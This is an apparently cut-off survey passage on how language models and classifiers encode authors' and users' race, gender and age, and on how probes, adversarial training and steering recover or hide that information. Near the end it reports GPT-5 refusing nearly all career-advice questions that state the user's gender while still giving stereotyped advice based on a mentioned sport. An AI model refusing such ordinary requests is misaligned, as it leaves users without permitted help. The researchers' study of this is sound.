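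The last hidden state therefore contains, in principle, as much information about an author's gender as the text does. Rounding the numbers can break this guarantee, and the theorem doesn't imply that the information is easy to find. An encrypted CV also preserves all the information in the original, but a simple classifier trained on encrypted CVs would probably learn nothing about the applicants. It is therefore more useful to ask how easily a probe of a given kind can recover gender from the hidden state.

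Experiments on untrained networks help to separate what training adds from what was already in the input. *No Training Required* (2019) fed trained word vectors into sentence encoders with random weights and got surprisingly good results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) randomised an entire language model, BERT, and a simple probe could still predict better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Each word gets a different random vector, so a probe can learn that the vector for "awful" tends to come with bad reviews. Similarly, a probe on an untrained model could learn that "netball" tends to come with women.

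Training makes features easier to read. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for meaningful features in three trained models and in untrained copies with random weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the untrained copies scored 0.60 to 0.68 and the trained models 0.76 to 0.84. So a gender probe that scores 0.65 may not show that training had any effect, unless the same probe scores lower on an untrained copy.

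### When and where models learn about age and gender

*SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) studied how the demographic information in language models changes with the amount of pretraining. It used probes to predict writers' gender from product reviews and social media posts, and their age group (under 35 or over 45) from the reviews. The models were an older type that learns by filling in missing words. The probes' success varied greatly with the kind of text. For the same model, the F1 score for gender was about 81% on Facebook posts by public figures but 57% on posts by members of the US Congress.

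To measure the effect of more data, the researchers compared separate models trained on different numbers of words.

| Words of training text | Average gain in F1 over the next smaller amount (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 million | – |
| 10 million | 2.61 |
| 100 million | 1.98 |
| 1 billion | 0.30 |
| 30 billion | 8.56 |

Lauscher and colleagues conclude that models acquire demographic knowledge slowly and that the gains do not level off. The averages suggest a less regular pattern, with little improvement between 100 million and 1 billion words and then a large jump. The jump may not be due to quantity alone. The smaller models were trained on Wikipedia and self-published books, while the largest, RoBERTa, was also trained on news and other web pages, which may be more like the test posts. Still, incidental retention can't easily explain the whole trend, because a network that only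 passed its input along would have no obvious reason to improve with more training text.

The demographic information was also spread widely through the models. Predictions from later layers tended to be slightly better, though in one model earlier layers often did better. Further training on tasks such as question answering and sentiment analysis did not increase this information and sometimes reduced it, mostly in the last five to ten layers. Training for another task can therefore overwrite demographic features as well as create them.

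### Training that turns a model into an assistant

After pretraining, developers train a model further on example conversations and on people's or other models' preferences between answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open-weight models before and after this post-training. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes on their hidden states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the change happened during training on example conversations.

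Post-training had the opposite effect on judgments about whether negated statements were true. Probes already detected the truth almost perfectly in every model, and post-training taught several models to use that information in their answers. In a separate experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 labelled judgments about news texts to the fine-tuning data. This changed the models' answers considerably but hardly changed what probes could detect at the text's own token positions.

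If demographics behave like authorship, training a chatbot not to guess a user's race could change its answers while leaving race easy to recover from its hidden states. Laubrock did not test demographic attributes, and the two kinds of judgment responded to post-training in opposite ways, so this possibility would need its own test, with probes of the hidden states before and after training.

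## Recovering race, gender and age from a classifier's hidden states

The second of the four claims is that a model's representation encodes the protected attribute. Elazar and Goldberg tested this in 2018 on small networks trained for tasks with no obvious connection to demographics. They recovered race, gender and age from the hidden states, then tried to remove this information and only partly succeeded. Many later studies reuse their data and method, and Elazar co-authored one of the main challenges to their results.

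### Leakage and guardedness

Let x be a text, h(x) its representation and z the author's group. Elazar and Goldberg say that z has leaked if someone can train a classifier to predict z from h(x) better than chance on unseen examples, and that z is guarded if no one can. Chance is the accuracy of always guessing the largest group, which is 50% for two groups of equal size.

Nobody can try every possible classifier, so later definitions specify a kind. *Null It Out* (2020) calls representations guarded with respect to a class of classifiers if none of them beats guessing the majority. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, give a definition in bits. Let V be a family of probes, such as all logistic regressions, which add up weighted numbers and turn the total into a probability. The information that this family can extract is

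I_V(h(X) → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h(X))

Here H_V(Z | h(X)) is the lowest average loss that any probe in V can reach, and H_V(Z) is the lowest loss possible without the representation. The representation is guarded against V if H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h(X)) is below some small number ε. With two equal groups, H_V(Z) is 1 bit, so if the best probe has a loss of 0.9 bits, probes in V can extract 0.1 bits. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a representation is perfectly guarded exactly when no probe in V has a lower loss than one that gives the same answer for everybody.

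The choice of probe family can completely change the result. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, and people fall into four equal clusters, with women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The best logistic regression gives everyone a 50% probability of being a woman, so it extracts no information about gender. A small network with a hidden layer can learn that the two numbers have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, and classify everyone correctly. The choice of score also matters. A straight line that separates one cluster from the other three can classify three of the four correctly, so accuracy would show leakage even though the logistic regression's loss shows none.

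Song and Shmatikov found a similar effect in practice. They attacked representations trained to hide sensitive attributes, using a network as powerful as the one used in that training. They recovered much more than earlier researchers had with logistic regression.

### The limit set by the text

An encoder computes h(x) from the text alone, so it has no other source of information about the author. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, therefore applies:

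I(Z; h(X)) ≤ I(Z; X)

The representation cannot hold more information about the author's group than the text does. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, in the usual design of language model, it can in principle hold just as much. Researchers still have to find out how much of this information a particular vector keeps and how easily a probe can read it.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) call for a rigorous measure of how easily a probe can extract information. Counting the probe's layers is not enough, because a network with one hidden layer can represent almost any function if that layer is large enough.

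The inequality holds for the total information, but Ravfogel and colleagues point out that it doesn't generally hold for I_V. A given kind of probe can extract more from a representation than from the raw text, because the encoder may already have done the harder computation. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes the same point about BERT, whose vectors contain no more information than the sentence itself but are much more useful to other programs.

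### Elazar and Goldberg's experiment

Elazar and Goldberg were concerned about credit, insurance and hiring, but they used tweets because they knew of no public dataset that combined texts, decisions and protected attributes in those fields.

For race, Elazar and Goldberg used tweets from DIAL, a corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. Its creators had estimated each author's race from the author's location and the words in the tweet. Elazar and Goldberg kept only estimates with a confidence above 80%, and used African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and White authors. For gender and age, they used tweets by 436 people from the 2016 PAN competition. Annotators had used these people's LinkedIn profiles to judge gender from names and photographs, and age from birth dates or the year a degree began. The age groups were 18–34 and 35 or over.

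Each network learned one of two tasks. In the sentiment task, it predicted whether a tweet had originally contained positive or negative emojis. In the mention task, it predicted whether the tweet had addressed another user. The researchers first deleted the emojis and user names. They also balanced the data so that half of the tweets with each task label came from each group. Knowing only an author's race therefore did not help predict sentiment.

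The encoder was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector after each word. The vector after the last word, a list of 300 numbers, was the representation h(x), which a small classifier used to perform the task. After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and computed the vectors for all the tweets. They then trained a probe, a second small network they call the attacker, to predict the author's group from the vectors alone.

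| Task | Attribute | Network trained directly on the attribute | Attacker, balanced data | Attacker, 80/20 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 73.5% |
| Mention | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 73.8% |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 64.0% |
| Mention | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

All three attributes could be predicted from the classifier's hidden states in the balanced data, although less accurately than by a network trained on the attribute directly. An accuracy of 64.5% on two equal groups implies that the hidden-state vector holds at least 0.06 bits of information about the author's group, out of a possible 1 bit. An accuracy of 83.9% implies at least 0.36 bits.

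In the last column, the researchers made the training data uneven. For instance, one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. They still trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, so that it couldn't score well just by detecting the sentiment from the vector and predicting the group that usually went with it. Race leakage from the sentiment task rose by nine percentage points, but age leakage hardly changed. Sentiment accuracy rose from 67.4% to 79.5%, as one would expect if the network was using dialect to predict sentiment.

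Elazar and Goldberg also tested DeepMoji, an existing encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis fits a sentence. Attackers recovered race from its vectors with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age with 67.1%. The race and age accuracies are slightly higher than those of the networks trained directly on the attribute. Those networks had far fewer tweets to learn from and probably missed clues that DeepMoji's vectors made easier to read, so the result doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality. Some of the leakage was to be expected, since groups differ in the emojis they use.

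### Training an encoder to hide an attribute

The researchers then tried to remove the attribute during training. They added an adversary, a classifier that tries to predict the author's group from h(x) while the encoder is still learning. The adversary's weights change to reduce its own loss. The encoder's weights change to reduce the task loss and increase the adversary's loss:

encoder and task classifier: minimise L(task) − L(adversary)

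adversary: minimise L(adversary)

Gradient reversal trains the adversary and trains the encoder to defeat it in a single pass. The encoder turns a tweet into a vector, and the task classifier and the adversary each make a prediction from it. The training program then works backwards from the two losses to calculate gradients, which measure how a small change to each number in the model would change the losses. It uses the adversary's gradients unchanged to improve the adversary, but multiplies them by −λ before passing them to the encoder, where λ is a positive number the researcher chooses. The encoder therefore changes in a direction that makes the adversary worse.

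Suppose raising one number in the vector would lower the task loss at a rate of 0.2 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the encoder's combined gradient is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so training lowers the number, which raises the task loss. With λ = 0.2, the gradient is −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, so training raises the number and strengthens the demographic clue.

Adversarial training did not remove all the demographic information from the encoders' vectors. In the sentiment and race experiment, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there (49.0% after 50 passes through the data). But when Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new attacker on its vectors, using the same design and the same tweets, the attacker reached 56.0%. In the other experiments, attackers reached 63.1% for race in the mention task, 58.5% for gender and 57.3% for age. On 166,000 tweets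 not used in the adversarial training, the attacker recovered race from the sentiment encoder with 59.7% accuracy.

An accuracy of 56% on one tweet can still matter if a system has many texts by the same person. If the attacker's errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 of that person's tweets would be right about 89% of the time. Errors about the same author are probably not independent, so the real accuracy would be lower.

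### Why the adversary missed what the attacker found

The adversary has to learn from vectors that keep changing, while the attacker can learn from a finished encoder, whose vectors are fixed. Suppose an encoder marks one group's tweets with +1 and the other's with −1. Once the adversary has learned this code, training can swap the signs, and it can swap them again once the adversary has learned the new code. The adversary might be right only half the time on average, even though a new classifier fitted to the vectors at any one point could identify the group perfectly.

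Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* when they penalised the encoder for letting the adversary give a high probability to the correct group. When there were only two groups, the encoder learned to make the adversary consistently choose the wrong one. A separate probe could still recover the attribute, because reversing those wrong choices gives the correct group.

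Elazar and Goldberg did not establish what had happened in their networks, but they tested several possible explanations. One was overfitting, in which the encoder would hide race in its training tweets but not in others. In that case, an attacker trained and tested only on those training tweets should have scored at chance. Instead, such attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3% across the four experiments.

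They also combined parts of two encoders. An attacker could predict race with 64.5% accuracy from one encoder and 54.8% from the other. Each encoder has a table of starting vectors for words and a recurrent part that combines them. The attacker's accuracy was 67.8% with the leakier encoder's recurrent part and the other's word vectors, but 59.3% with the reverse combination. Most of the leakage therefore came from how the network combined words.

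Individual words contributed too. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times and looked for tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers classified consistently. Words in those tweets were rarer than words in tweets that split the attackers evenly. A rare word's vector gets few updates in training, so it may stay associated with one group. The correctly classified tweets included unusual spellings such as "Bestfrand" and phrases such as "Going over Bae house".

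### Attempts at a stronger adversary

Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and up to ten adversaries at once. The best setting for hiding race in the sentiment task was five adversaries, which lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%. Two adversaries hid race less well than one, with the attacker reaching 57.4%. Larger adversaries did not help hide race, though some helped hide gender and age.

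In the sentiment task, the attacker scored 60.2% with λ = 3, but raising λ to 5 or using ten adversaries prevented the network from learning the task at all. Adding layers, restarting the adversary at intervals and combining the best methods brought no further improvement.

Uneven data made the problem harder. In the 80/20 version of the sentiment task, one adversary reduced the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%, and five reduced it to 58.6%. A single larger adversary reduced it less than one of standard size, to between 63.8% and 69.4%. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that nobody should trust an adversary's score during training without checking it with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data.

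Song and Shmatikov also found that stronger adversarial training could fail. In their network that predicted Twitter users' ages, the training reduced an attacker's accuracy at identifying the author only from 38% to 34%, while the network's accuracy at predicting age fell from 76% to 58%. They then trained another network to convert the protected vectors into a form resembling unprotected ones, which raised the attacker's accuracy to almost 37%.

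### Do the gender and age results apply to other writers?

An attacker can succeed without learning anything general about gender or age. The PAN data contained many tweets from each of only a few hundred people. If an attacker learns to recognise a user who always writes about the same football club, and learns that this user is labelled as a man over 35, it will classify that user's other tweets correctly. Song and Shmatikov's results, also from PAN tweets, show that hidden states can contain enough information to recognise some authors.

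Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, distinguish three kinds of correlation that an attacker might use. Prevalent correlations hold in most contexts, as when someone writes "as a mother". Sample-specific correlations hold only in a certain domain or sample. For example, the word "bling" might suggest one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. Accidental correlations are coincidences in a finite dataset, with no real connection to the attribute.

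To find out which kind the attackers had learned, Barrett and colleagues repeated the gender and age experiments with the original code. They tested the trained attackers on 10,000 PAN tweets by people who were not in the training data, and on text from other sources. Every test set was balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%. In the table, "ordinary" means an encoder trained without an adversary.

| Test texts | Age, ordinary | Age, adversarial | Gender, ordinary | Gender, adversarial |
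|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN tweets by new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other people | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Tweets from a crowdsourced dataset | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Outside the PAN tweets, the attackers' accuracy was nearly always close to chance, even on unprotected encoders. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers relied on patterns specific to the original sample, which would not bias a model's decisions about new texts.

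They also looked at the tweets that ten attackers, each trained on a different half of the data, classified correctly and with the most confidence. They showed some of the gender examples to 28 people, who could not reliably tell whether a man or a woman had written them. The phrases most closely linked to the attackers' predictions had no intuitive connection with gender or age.

The first row of the table fits the conclusion less well. The attackers beat chance on PAN tweets by people who were not in the training data, so they can't have relied only on recognising authors. The age figure of 67.9% is even higher than the 64.8% that Elazar and Goldberg got by training a network directly on age. But it may be unreliable, because PAN supplied up to 1,000 tweets per person. A test set of 10,000 tweets may therefore represent only a few dozen people, and a handful of unusual authors could change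 the result considerably.

The other rows show that the attackers' rules did not transfer, but the representations of blogs or reviews may still have contained information about gender and age. An attacker that learned from accessory reviews what "bling" indicates about age would fail on film reviews, but a new attacker trained on film reviews might recover age from the same word, using vectors from the same encoder. Barrett and colleagues did not train new attackers on the other sources, so they did not test whether gender and age could be recovered from those representations.

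Whether this matters depends on how an organisation uses the encoder. If the organisation trains a decision classifier once and applies it to a different population, a pattern found only in the training sample should not cause systematic differences between men and women in that population, as Barrett and colleagues argue. But if an employer regularly retrains a classifier on its own applications, the classifier could pick up new correlations each time. The employer's future applicants may also resemble its past ones closely enough for such patterns to persist.

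Barrett and colleagues say their results don't show whether the PAN data are biased, whether other models trained on the data would be biased, or whether adversarial training is a good method. They also don't dispute that adversarial training can fail to remove an attribute. For gender and age, then, the original experiment is good evidence of leakage within the PAN tweets but weak evidence about anything else.

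### What the race labels measure

Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, and the case for race leakage is stronger in one respect. The DIAL corpus has millions of authors, with an average of about 21 tweets each, so recognising individual authors probably explains little of an attacker's success. The attacker also reached 59.7% accuracy on unseen tweets even though the encoder had been trained to hide race. But those tweets were from the same corpus, so the result doesn't show that the attacker would work on other corpora.

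A more serious problem is that nobody asked the users their race. The labels come partly from the words in the tweets, so an attacker may only be relearning the labelling rule. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), which still uses DIAL as a benchmark, describes its labels as proxies based on dialect. A Black user who tweets in Standard American English could have the wrong label, and an attacker that predicted it would be scored as correct. Keeping only labels with a confidence above 80% also removed many of the users who would have been hardest to classify, which probably raised the scores.

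Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge that DIAL is an extreme case, in which language strongly predicts the attribute. They showed that networks trained to predict sentiment or mentions keep information about dialect. Dialect is a proxy for race, so this could still lead to unequal treatment of Black and White authors. But the 64.5% and 71.5% figures do not measure how often an attacker would correctly identify people's self-reported race.

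### Leakage in newer models

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the experiments with BERT, a much larger model than the LSTM. They fine-tuned it on the same tasks, then trained probes on its representations. The race results are for the sentiment task, and the gender and age results are for the mention task.

| Encoder | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
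| LSTM with five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |
| BERT | 81.2% | 68.5% | 60.1% |
| BERT with adversarial scrubbing | 58.2% | 50.8% | 54.7% |

The larger model leaked much more about race and gender, but a similar amount about age. Adversarial scrubbing, the method Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, removed most of the leakage and reduced the accuracy of predicting gender almost to chance. They prepared the data with Elazar and Goldberg's code, so the doubts about the labels and the small number of PAN authors apply here as well.

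They also measured how easily a probe could learn the attribute. Their measure, minimum description length, is roughly the number of bits needed to communicate the correct labels to someone who has the representations and is gradually learning to predict the labels from them. The easier the attribute is to read, the fewer bits are needed. Fine-tuning BERT on sentiment reduced the description length for race by 27%, so race became easier to read even though the model wasn't being trained to predict it. But gender became harder to read when BERT was fine-tuned to predict occupations from short professional biographies. A probe's F1 score for predicting the gender of the person described fell from 99.2% to 62.3%.

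Later attackers have still recovered race from representations meant to hide it. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tried several nonlinear attackers on each representation and reported the most accurate one. On versions of BERT fine-tuned for the two DIAL tasks, attackers could still predict race with accuracy 12 to 13 percentage points above chance after the best earlier removal methods had been applied. Newer methods, including the one introduced in that paper, do better, though Simai and colleagues warn that an attribute can be so closely tied to the task that hiding it also removes useful information.

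*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tested a Qwen language model that, like an LSTM, keeps a running state as it reads. The attack predicted authors' demographics from only 0.174% of the numbers in that state, chosen without reference to the labels, and did not use the text. It was tested only on authors absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by recognising them. Across 300 authors, its age estimates were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median. It came within five years for 47.7% of authors, compared with 24.0% for the baseline. It also predicted sex, relationship status and education better than always guessing the most common category. The data came from SynthPAI, a collection of comments that language models wrote in the roles of invented people. Such characters may express their age and sex more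 stereotypically than real people do, so the accuracy could be lower for real authors.

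## How chatbots represent the person they are talking to

A user model is information about the user that is encoded in a language model's hidden states. Researchers have used probes to read this information from several chatbots, and have changed the chatbots' answers by editing it. A program that only counts words does about as well as the probes on some of the same conversations, which makes the probe results harder to interpret.

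### What would show that a user model exists

A user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar may get an answer in euros. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, call the attribute that a model's answers take for granted its revealed belief. To measure it, they add requests to the end of a conversation x, and a second language model judges what each answer assumes about the user. They then set two requirements for any decoder Â that reads an attribute from the hidden states h(x):

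consistency: Â(h(x)) = revealed belief after x

control: if an edit to h(x) changes the decoded attribute from a to a′, later answers change to fit a′

A chatbot that wrongly treats Oluchi Brennan as a man still has a user model, because neither requirement depends on the user's real attributes. On real conversations, the gender predictions of the decoder that Choi and colleagues trained matched Llama 3.1 8B's revealed belief 73% of the time, but the user's own survey answer 61%.

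A user model should also represent the user, not anyone else the conversation mentions. A recruiter of any gender who pastes Brennan's reference into a chatbot fills the conversation with "she" and "her". A probe could predict users' gender fairly well even if the hidden states encoded only the number of feminine words in a conversation, provided that people in the data mostly wrote about themselves.

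### Probes on role-played conversations

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal representation of the user in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot. They needed conversations with users whose demographics they knew, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. This produced 2,900 to 4,500 conversations for each attribute.

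The researchers trained linear probes at two points in the text. The reading probes used the hidden state after an extra prompt that asked about the user, and their accuracy ranged from 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the attribute. The control probes used the hidden state at the end of the user's message, and their accuracy ranged from 0.91 to 0.96.

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. In steering, researchers add a multiple of this direction to the hidden states while the model runs, to see whether its output changes. In one example, Chen and colleagues steered a chatbot toward representing the user as having low socioeconomic status, and its answer to a question about travel to Hawaii left out the direct flights.

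The team also built a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings during a chat, and 19 people tried it. After six turns the readings were right 78% of the time, but less accurate for women. The sample is small, but these results are a better guide to ordinary use than the accuracy on role-played users.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended their earlier work to several open-weight chatbots in *What Kind of User Are You?*. They measured how a user's attributes affected the chatbots' hidden states, and then how editing those states affected answers to 120 requests. The edits had the same effect as stating the attribute in the prompt. As the researchers gradually edited the hidden states toward higher socioeconomic status, the chatbot suggested more expensive items.

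They also tested their probes on Reddit comments by real people who had reported their own gender. Without further training, the probes were right 89.5% of the time. The results cover only men and women, because they dropped non-binary users after finding that the generated conversations confused being non-binary with sexual orientation.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the user model is a basic mechanism of implicit social cognition in chatbots. This claim is broad given that their evidence comes mainly from conversations in which one language model played a person talking to another model.

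### From stated facts to names, jobs and tastes

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes only on messages in which users stated their demographics outright, then tested the same probes on messages that hinted at them. They used four models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B from the United States.

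Their training set had 2,500 messages with stated attributes and 500 ordinary questions that stated none. Each attribute had two values: male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor. The messages also described other people, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so a probe could not succeed just by detecting mentions of wealth. The researchers translated a quarter of the messages into ten other languages.

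They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On unseen messages with stated attributes, the AUC was above 0.98 for the three larger models and above 0.92 for OLMo.

The probes also responded to names. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took the 50 most common first names for each gender and the 50 most common surnames among Black Americans and among White Americans, and put each into 25 short messages. On Magistral's hidden states, the gender probe had an AUC of 0.989 for first names, and the race probe had an AUC of 0.984 for surnames.

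The researchers wrote messages in which the user mentioned one of 50 jobs. They compared the gender readings with the share of women in each job, and the class readings with hourly pay, using US Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the jobs rank in exactly the same order by probe reading and by statistic.

| Model | Gender reading and share of women | Class reading and hourly pay |
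|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

The gender readings followed the workforce closely, but the class readings did so only for GPT-OSS. Some of this difference may be because pay is an imperfect measure of what people mean by "rich".

For tastes, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the probes' readings with a survey in which 398 Americans had placed 59 items, such as sports, foods and vehicles, on scales of gender, race and class. They took pairs of items that the respondents had clearly separated and checked whether the probes put them in the same order. For GPT-OSS, the order matched for 80.3% of pairs on gender and race and 68.3% on class, compared with 50% expected by chance. On class, the figure was 88.9% for vehicles but only 52.6% for music and 51.2% for clothes.

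OLMo's developers have published its training text, so the researchers could look for the source of these associations. They searched a sample of 10 billion tokens for mentions of the jobs and sports, and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person doing each one. The share of women in the text for each job or sport correlated with OLMo's gender readings, at 0.80 for jobs and 0.78 for sports. This is consistent with the associations coming from word statistics, but establishing the cause would require changing the corpus and retraining the model.

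They also steered the models by moving the hidden states along these directions. Steering along the race direction shifted a model's guess about where the user's parents came from between France and Nigeria. The gender direction changed whether it guessed the user was called Luna or Max, and the class direction changed whether it guessed the user lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan.

### Career advice that follows a user's sport

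Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then tested whether hints about gender affect advice. They used 200 pairs of jobs, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, and asked which job would suit the user. In one condition, users stated their gender, as in "As a man, should I try being a doctor or a nurse?" In the other, a note in the system prompt (the chatbot's background instructions) mentioned a sport the user played, imitating the memory that commercial chatbots keep between conversations. The researchers chose sports that their probes had linked with men or women.

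GPT-5 refused more than 98% of the requests that mentioned gender and asked for more context. It answered when the system prompt mentioned a sport, and its advice varied with the sport. For sports that the probes linked to men, it recommended the stereotypically male job 82.7% of the time.

The paper describes the 62.5% figure for sports linked to women in two ways. According to the main text, it is also the share of recommendations that were for the male job, so the gap between the two kinds of sport is about 20 percentage points. According to the chart's caption, it is the share of stereotypical recommendations, which would mean that GPT-5 recommended the male job to these users only 37.5% of the time and that the gap is about 45 points.

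Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that naming a sport influenced advice as strongly as stating the user's gender. The figures they cite for this come from two different models, 68.1% for GPT-5 when given sports and 61.8% for GPT-OSS when given the user's gender, so differences between the models may affect the comparison.

A sport might also change the advice without any inference about gender. For instance, a model might recommend physical work to a boxer because boxers are strong. GPT-5's hidden states are not public, so the researchers could not check what its answers depended on, and their steering experiments on the open models used other questions. Still, GPT-5's advice in the experiment depended on cues associated with gender, even though the model refused to discuss gender.

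Their test with first names is less open to this objection, because a first name says little about someone's physical strength. When the system prompt contained a typically female name, GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often as for male names. It suggested jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male names as for female ones. The test used only ten names, with 50 repetitions each.

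### How much the words alone reveal

The main objection to the probe results concerns the conversations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little without two reference points. One is a floor, such as the text floor from counting words, and the other is a ceiling, the best score that the whole input allows. The distance between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

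U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A gender probe might have an accuracy of 0.94, with a ceiling of 1. If counting words gives an accuracy of 0.60, the headroom is 0.40 and the probe recovers 0.34, or 85% of the headroom. If counting words gives 0.92, the headroom is 0.08 and the probe recovers 0.02, or 25%. Garg found the second case for gender in the role-played conversations from 2024.

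Garg computed the text floor by training classifiers on the published conversations, using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, weighted by how distinctive each was. The last column of the table shows the results for a classifier trained on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones generated by Llama-2-Chat.

| Attribute | Chance | Text floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Text floor across generators |
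|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | – |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the text floor, and every control probe scores below it. The floor was about as high when Garg used only the user's side of the conversation, so the clues were in what the role-played users wrote. It fell when the classifier was applied to conversations written by a different program, which suggests that some of the clues came from how each program plays, say, an older woman.

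According to Garg, the published probe accuracies can neither establish nor rule out a user model in Llama-2-Chat. A chatbot whose hidden states only record the words the user typed could produce the same accuracy as one whose hidden states also contain a separate estimate of the user's gender. If the typed words reveal gender 94% of the time, probes on both chatbots could score 0.94. The role-played conversations cannot be used to distinguish the two because their generators wrote them to reveal the attribute.

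A better test uses a situation where word counts fail. In an example Garg gives, earlier researchers trained probes to tell true comparisons of numbers from false ones, then tested them on translations from Spanish. The probes reached an accuracy of 0.97 on the translations, while a word-count classifier trained on the comparisons reached 0.49, no better than chance. The words that identify a false comparison don't help identify a false translation, so the probes must have used something that the language model had computed or learned earlier.

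### What transfer and steering add

The experiments with names and jobs have a similar design. A word-count classifier trained on messages such as "I'm a woman" would not learn to link "Molly" with women or "plumber" with men. Its accuracy on messages that give only a name or job, the text floor, should therefore be close to chance, although nobody has published the figure. If so, the AUC of 0.989 for first names is far above the text floor, and the language model must have learned the link between name and gender in its own training. Accuracy was also high on a new kind of text, at 89.5% for Reddit writers, whereas the attackers that Barrett and colleagues tested on new sources mostly failed. But a word-count classifier might also have worked on Reddit, and the published summary gives no text floor for comparison.

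Probes that still work on names and jobs may be detecting associations with those words rather than information about the user. Word embeddings also place "nurse" nearer to women, even though they have no user. To test whether the information was about the user, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran their probes on messages that described two people, such as a pregnant user who was given a seat by a poor Black man, and the probes stayed accurate. However, their printed examples of messages with names and jobs mention only the user. Testing a message such as "My assistant is called Molly" would help show whether another person's name changes the gender the probes predict for the user.

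Another test is to change the user mid-conversation. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, the age that probes read from a model typically took about one turn to adjust to a new user. It changed at once when the conversation included an announcement that someone else had taken over. A running tally of all the words so far would adjust more slowly, so this is some evidence that the readings track the current user. However, the probes were trained on the role-played conversations, so they may partly track GPT-3.5's style of playing each age group.

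Steering avoids the problem of the text floor because the words of the conversation stay the same, so they cannot explain a change in the answer. But steering along a direction can affect more than the attribute the direction is named after. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a chosen attribute, such as female instead of male, and then asked it multiple-choice questions about the user. The answer about the chosen attribute flipped in 78% of cases, compared with 13% for a random direction of the same size. Answers about the other twelve attributes also flipped, in 37% of cases on average. If the advice to a user changes after steering, the cause may therefore be an attribute that the researchers did not mean to change.

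### Stated facts and natural conversations

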